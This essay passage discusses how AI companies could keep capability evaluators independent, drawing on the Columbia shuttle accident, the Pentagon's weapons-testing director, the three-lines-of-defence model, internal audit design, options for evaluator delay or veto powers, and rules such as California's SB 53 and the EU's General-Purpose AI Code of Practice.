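The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers had wanted photographs of the wing taken in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had gradually come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that managers were under pressure to keep to the schedule for building the space station.

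The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost. It would control the technical requirements and be the only body that could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power to define an anomaly closely resembles the power to make the threshold determination in an AI company. If somebody outside the shuttle programme had held that power before 2003, managers would have found it harder to reclassify the foam as routine.

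NASA later left the final decision to its administrator. Before *Discovery*'s launch in July 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because they were still worried about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two did not appeal, because the astronauts could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. *Discovery* landed safely, but that doesn't show Griffin was right, because risky launches usually succeed. Still, everyone could see what the assessors had concluded and who had overruled them. No public account of an AI company's release shows both.

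The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, so a programme manager can't suppress a bad result. A major weapon normally can't enter full production until the director has reported on its tests. But the director can't stop the purchase, so the Pentagon may go ahead even after a critical report.

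In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, and to stop using contractors. He said this would remove duplicated work. The director kept the same legal powers, but a smaller staff can observe fewer tests and check fewer claims. An AI company's executives could similarly weaken an evaluation team by moving engineers off it or cutting its computing budget, without overruling any of its findings. The Columbia board insisted on separate funding, which addresses this danger, but officials at headquarters who want a launch can cut that budget too.

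### Three lines of defence

Many banks and other large firms divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called "lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could do the same.

The first line consists of the builders, who develop the products and manage their risks under managers ranging from the head of a single research project to the chief technology officer. The second line consists of risk specialists, including lawyers and compliance staff, who help and challenge the builders. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two. It is independent of management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

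Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at virology. The builders would have to add safeguards and show that the safeguards work. The risk specialists might question whether the tests resembled what a beginner would do, or whether the safeguards had been tested only against easy attacks. The auditors would ask whether the specialists had got the version of the model they needed, whether anyone had softened their report, and whether the people who approved the release had read it.

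Capability evaluators would fit best in the second line, where they would be close enough to the builders to learn how a model works but would report to a chief risk officer instead of the head of product. But a veto could complicate this placement. Schuett puts the legal department in the second line if it only supports the builders, and in the first if it is responsible for making sure the company obeys the law. By the same reasoning, evaluators who could block a release would no longer be purely second-line staff, and somebody else would have to check their decisions.

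The third line matters because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett argues that directors need an independent ally inside the company. Outside auditors can help, but they may lack context or access and usually review the company at only one point in time.

This structure has well-known weaknesses. The builders often earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. Risk specialists may come to share the builders' outlook, lack the skill to challenge them, or fail to realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Each of the three groups may assume that another has dealt with a problem. In some firms, internal auditors arrive too late or side with management.

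The model's popularity is poor evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. However, the sample was small, and the survey measured perceived rather than actual risk.

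When Schuett wrote, the big technology companies had internal auditors who mostly dealt with business risks, and smaller AI laboratories usually had none. Stix and colleagues propose two further bodies for models that only a company's own staff use. An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about these deployments and enforce the company's safety framework. They would help cover internal use, which a review before public release misses, but a company that added them to the three lines of defense would have to be very clear about who was responsible for what.

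### How could an internal audit work?

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices for a company that wants internal auditors.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model, the systems around it, or the company's governance | Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest and hold up releases most |
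| Who does it | Employees, an outside firm, or a mixture | Employees know the company and keep its secrets; outsiders look more independent |
| How often | Yearly, two to four times a year, after an unexpected event, or continuously by software | Frequent audits stay current but take up the time of safety staff |
| What auditors see | Organisation charts and policies; procedures; interviews and incident records; model weights and logs | Fuller access gives stronger assurance but increases the danger of leaks |

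Governance audits are the kind most relevant to evaluators' independence, because they examine who may decide what and whether those people had the right information. They cost the least, and their findings stay valid longest because reporting lines change less often than models. But they can be misleading on their own. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and procedures but left known security flaws unpatched until attackers exploited them in 2017.

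Governance auditors need interviews as well as documents. An organisation chart may show that the head of evaluation reports to the chief risk officer, but it won't show that the head of product rewrites the evaluation summaries. An auditor could compare the evaluators' first drafts with the versions that executives read, and ask the evaluators about each important change. According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors without this access can assess whether a control is well designed but not whether it works.

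Yearly audits are normal in other industries, but they may be too slow here. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days. At that rate, about three releases would go out between yearly audits. Auditors could instead carry out a limited review in six to eight weeks after something unexpected, such as a release without a required sign-off. Software could also check the logs continuously, but someone would need to check that the software worked properly.

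Gomez and colleagues think a mixture of in-house and outside staff offers the best balance. A chief audit executive inside the company would plan the work and bring in outside specialists. The company's own auditors could handle the most sensitive material. But the people who best understand model evaluations already work on the safety team. If they become auditors, they may judge tests they helped design, so a company would need a waiting period before they could audit their former work.

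### Should evaluators advise, go to the board, delay a release or veto it?

These structures protect evaluators' jobs and information, but don't determine how much authority they should have. A company could let evaluators advise, report directly to its board, delay a release for a limited time, or veto it.

If evaluators only advise, the person who has to answer for the release makes the decision, and the evaluators can describe a danger without having to weigh it against the benefits of release. But executives can ignore the evaluators' advice. OpenAI has chosen this arrangement, and its chief executive may overrule its Safety Advisory Group. In an early example involving outside experts, the US Food and Drug Administration asked three independent scientists to settle a dispute over the sweetener aspartame. After more than a year, they concluded that the agency should not approve it. The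 commissioner rejected their conclusion, questioning their science and their reading of the law.

The 1983 committee wanted independent reviewers to advise agencies without binding them, but it proposed conditions that would make the advice harder to ignore. Reviewers would report before an agency announced its intentions, because an agency that had announced them had in practice already decided. They would comment in writing, and the agency would have to show that it had considered their comments. Reviewers could also examine any assessment they chose, including one behind a decision not to regulate. An AI company could easily adopt all of these conditions. Its evaluators would report before anyone set a launch date, and they could examine updates that managers considered too minor to test.

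A direct line to the board adds protection against executives who soften or withhold a finding, and it brings the finding to people who can replace the chief executive. But directors may meet too rarely to affect a launch, and they may not understand the results. Managers may also stop speaking frankly to evaluators who could repeat their remarks to a director. Regular meetings would help with some of this. An evaluator who sees the board every month can mention a worry without appearing to accuse anyone, as they would if they had to ask for a special meeting.

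The power to delay suits the common situation where evaluators don't think a model is dangerous but haven't had time to find out. SecureBio, which had four days, might have used it to finish its original tests. Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost a company $100 million and might prevent a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage. From the public's point of view, the delay is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the disaster. If the company would pay only $1 billion of the damage, its own break-even point is 10%. If the chance is between 1% and 10%, an executive who considers only the company's money will release the model too soon.

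The objection to a power to delay is that evaluators could use it repeatedly, which would amount to a veto. OpenAI gave a similar concern as its reason for letting the chief executive act without the Safety Advisory Group. A fixed limit of, for example, ten working days per model, which only the board could extend, would address most of this concern. Executives could wait out the ten days, but they would then have to decide knowing the new results. A limited delay also does little about a danger that evaluators have already established and executives are willing to accept.

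A veto would deal with that danger. The company could not overlook evaluators whose agreement it needed, and managers would have a reason to involve them early and give them enough time. H.R. 638, a bill before Congress in the early 1980s, would have given scientists a similar power. It proposed a council of 15 full-time scientists whose findings on disputed science would bind the regulatory agencies. The 1983 committee opposed moving assessments outside the agencies in this way.

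The main worry about a veto is that it turns evaluators into decision-makers. They would have to weigh safeguards, customers and competitors as well as their own test results, and would face the pressure that separation was meant to remove. An executive who can't overrule the evaluators will try to persuade them before they write anything, or will appoint more agreeable evaluators.

This argument is good but easy to overstate, because withholding a veto doesn't free evaluators from pressure. Those who only advise already face it when their findings trigger expensive safeguards. A veto-holder with a fixed term and a protected budget, whom only the board could dismiss, might resist pressure better than an adviser whom any manager can reassign. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a company can maintain such protections. The cuts at the Pentagon are a reason for doubt, because they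 happened even though the test director's position is established in law.

A company could also give the veto to someone who doesn't run the tests, such as a chief risk officer or a committee of the board. The evaluators would make the final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold. If it has, the company could not release it without the promised safeguards unless the veto-holder granted an exception in writing. As in the Columbia board's plan, nobody responsible for the schedule could waive a requirement. This would not protect the evaluators from pressure over their finding, but they would not have to weigh it against the company's revenue, and an executive who wanted to release the model anyway would have to persuade the veto-holder instead.

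For most companies, this structure looks better than giving evaluators a veto over the release. It fails if the veto-holder always grants exceptions. Internal auditors could check for this by counting the exceptions.

### What do the rules require?

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which roughly correspond to parts of the three-lines model. But it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that ignored its evaluators would risk only embarrassment.

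Illinois has an audit law, but an audit protects evaluators only if the auditor examines how managers treated the evaluators' findings. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat also suggests that how reliable an audit is depends a good deal on who chooses and pays the auditor.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, how it reviews those assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures this happens. It must also describe how the company uses outside assessors. The law doesn't require companies to give evaluators a separate reporting line or any power over a release, so a company could comply with a framework in which the chief executive makes every decision.

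SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These protections could matter a great deal to an evaluator who believes a release would be catastrophic. They would help less if a manager changed "probably dangerous" to "possibly dangerous" in a summary, because that edit may neither create a substantial danger of catastrophe nor break the law.

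The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a duty to keep evaluators independent. Companies may sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Gomez and colleagues explain that Commitment 8 of the code requires a company to decide and record who is responsible for checking that its management of systemic risk works, and that the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company may choose whether employees or outsiders do the checking.

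Commitment 8 also bars the executive who monitors systemic risk from running activities that create it, such as research and product development. This separates reporting lines, but only at the top of the company. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include giving the staff who assess risk incentives and "sufficient independence" to do so without bias, but the code doesn't define "sufficient". One company might therefore give its evaluators fixed terms and their own budget, while another might add a sentence about independence to its staff handbook and leave their reporting lines as they were.
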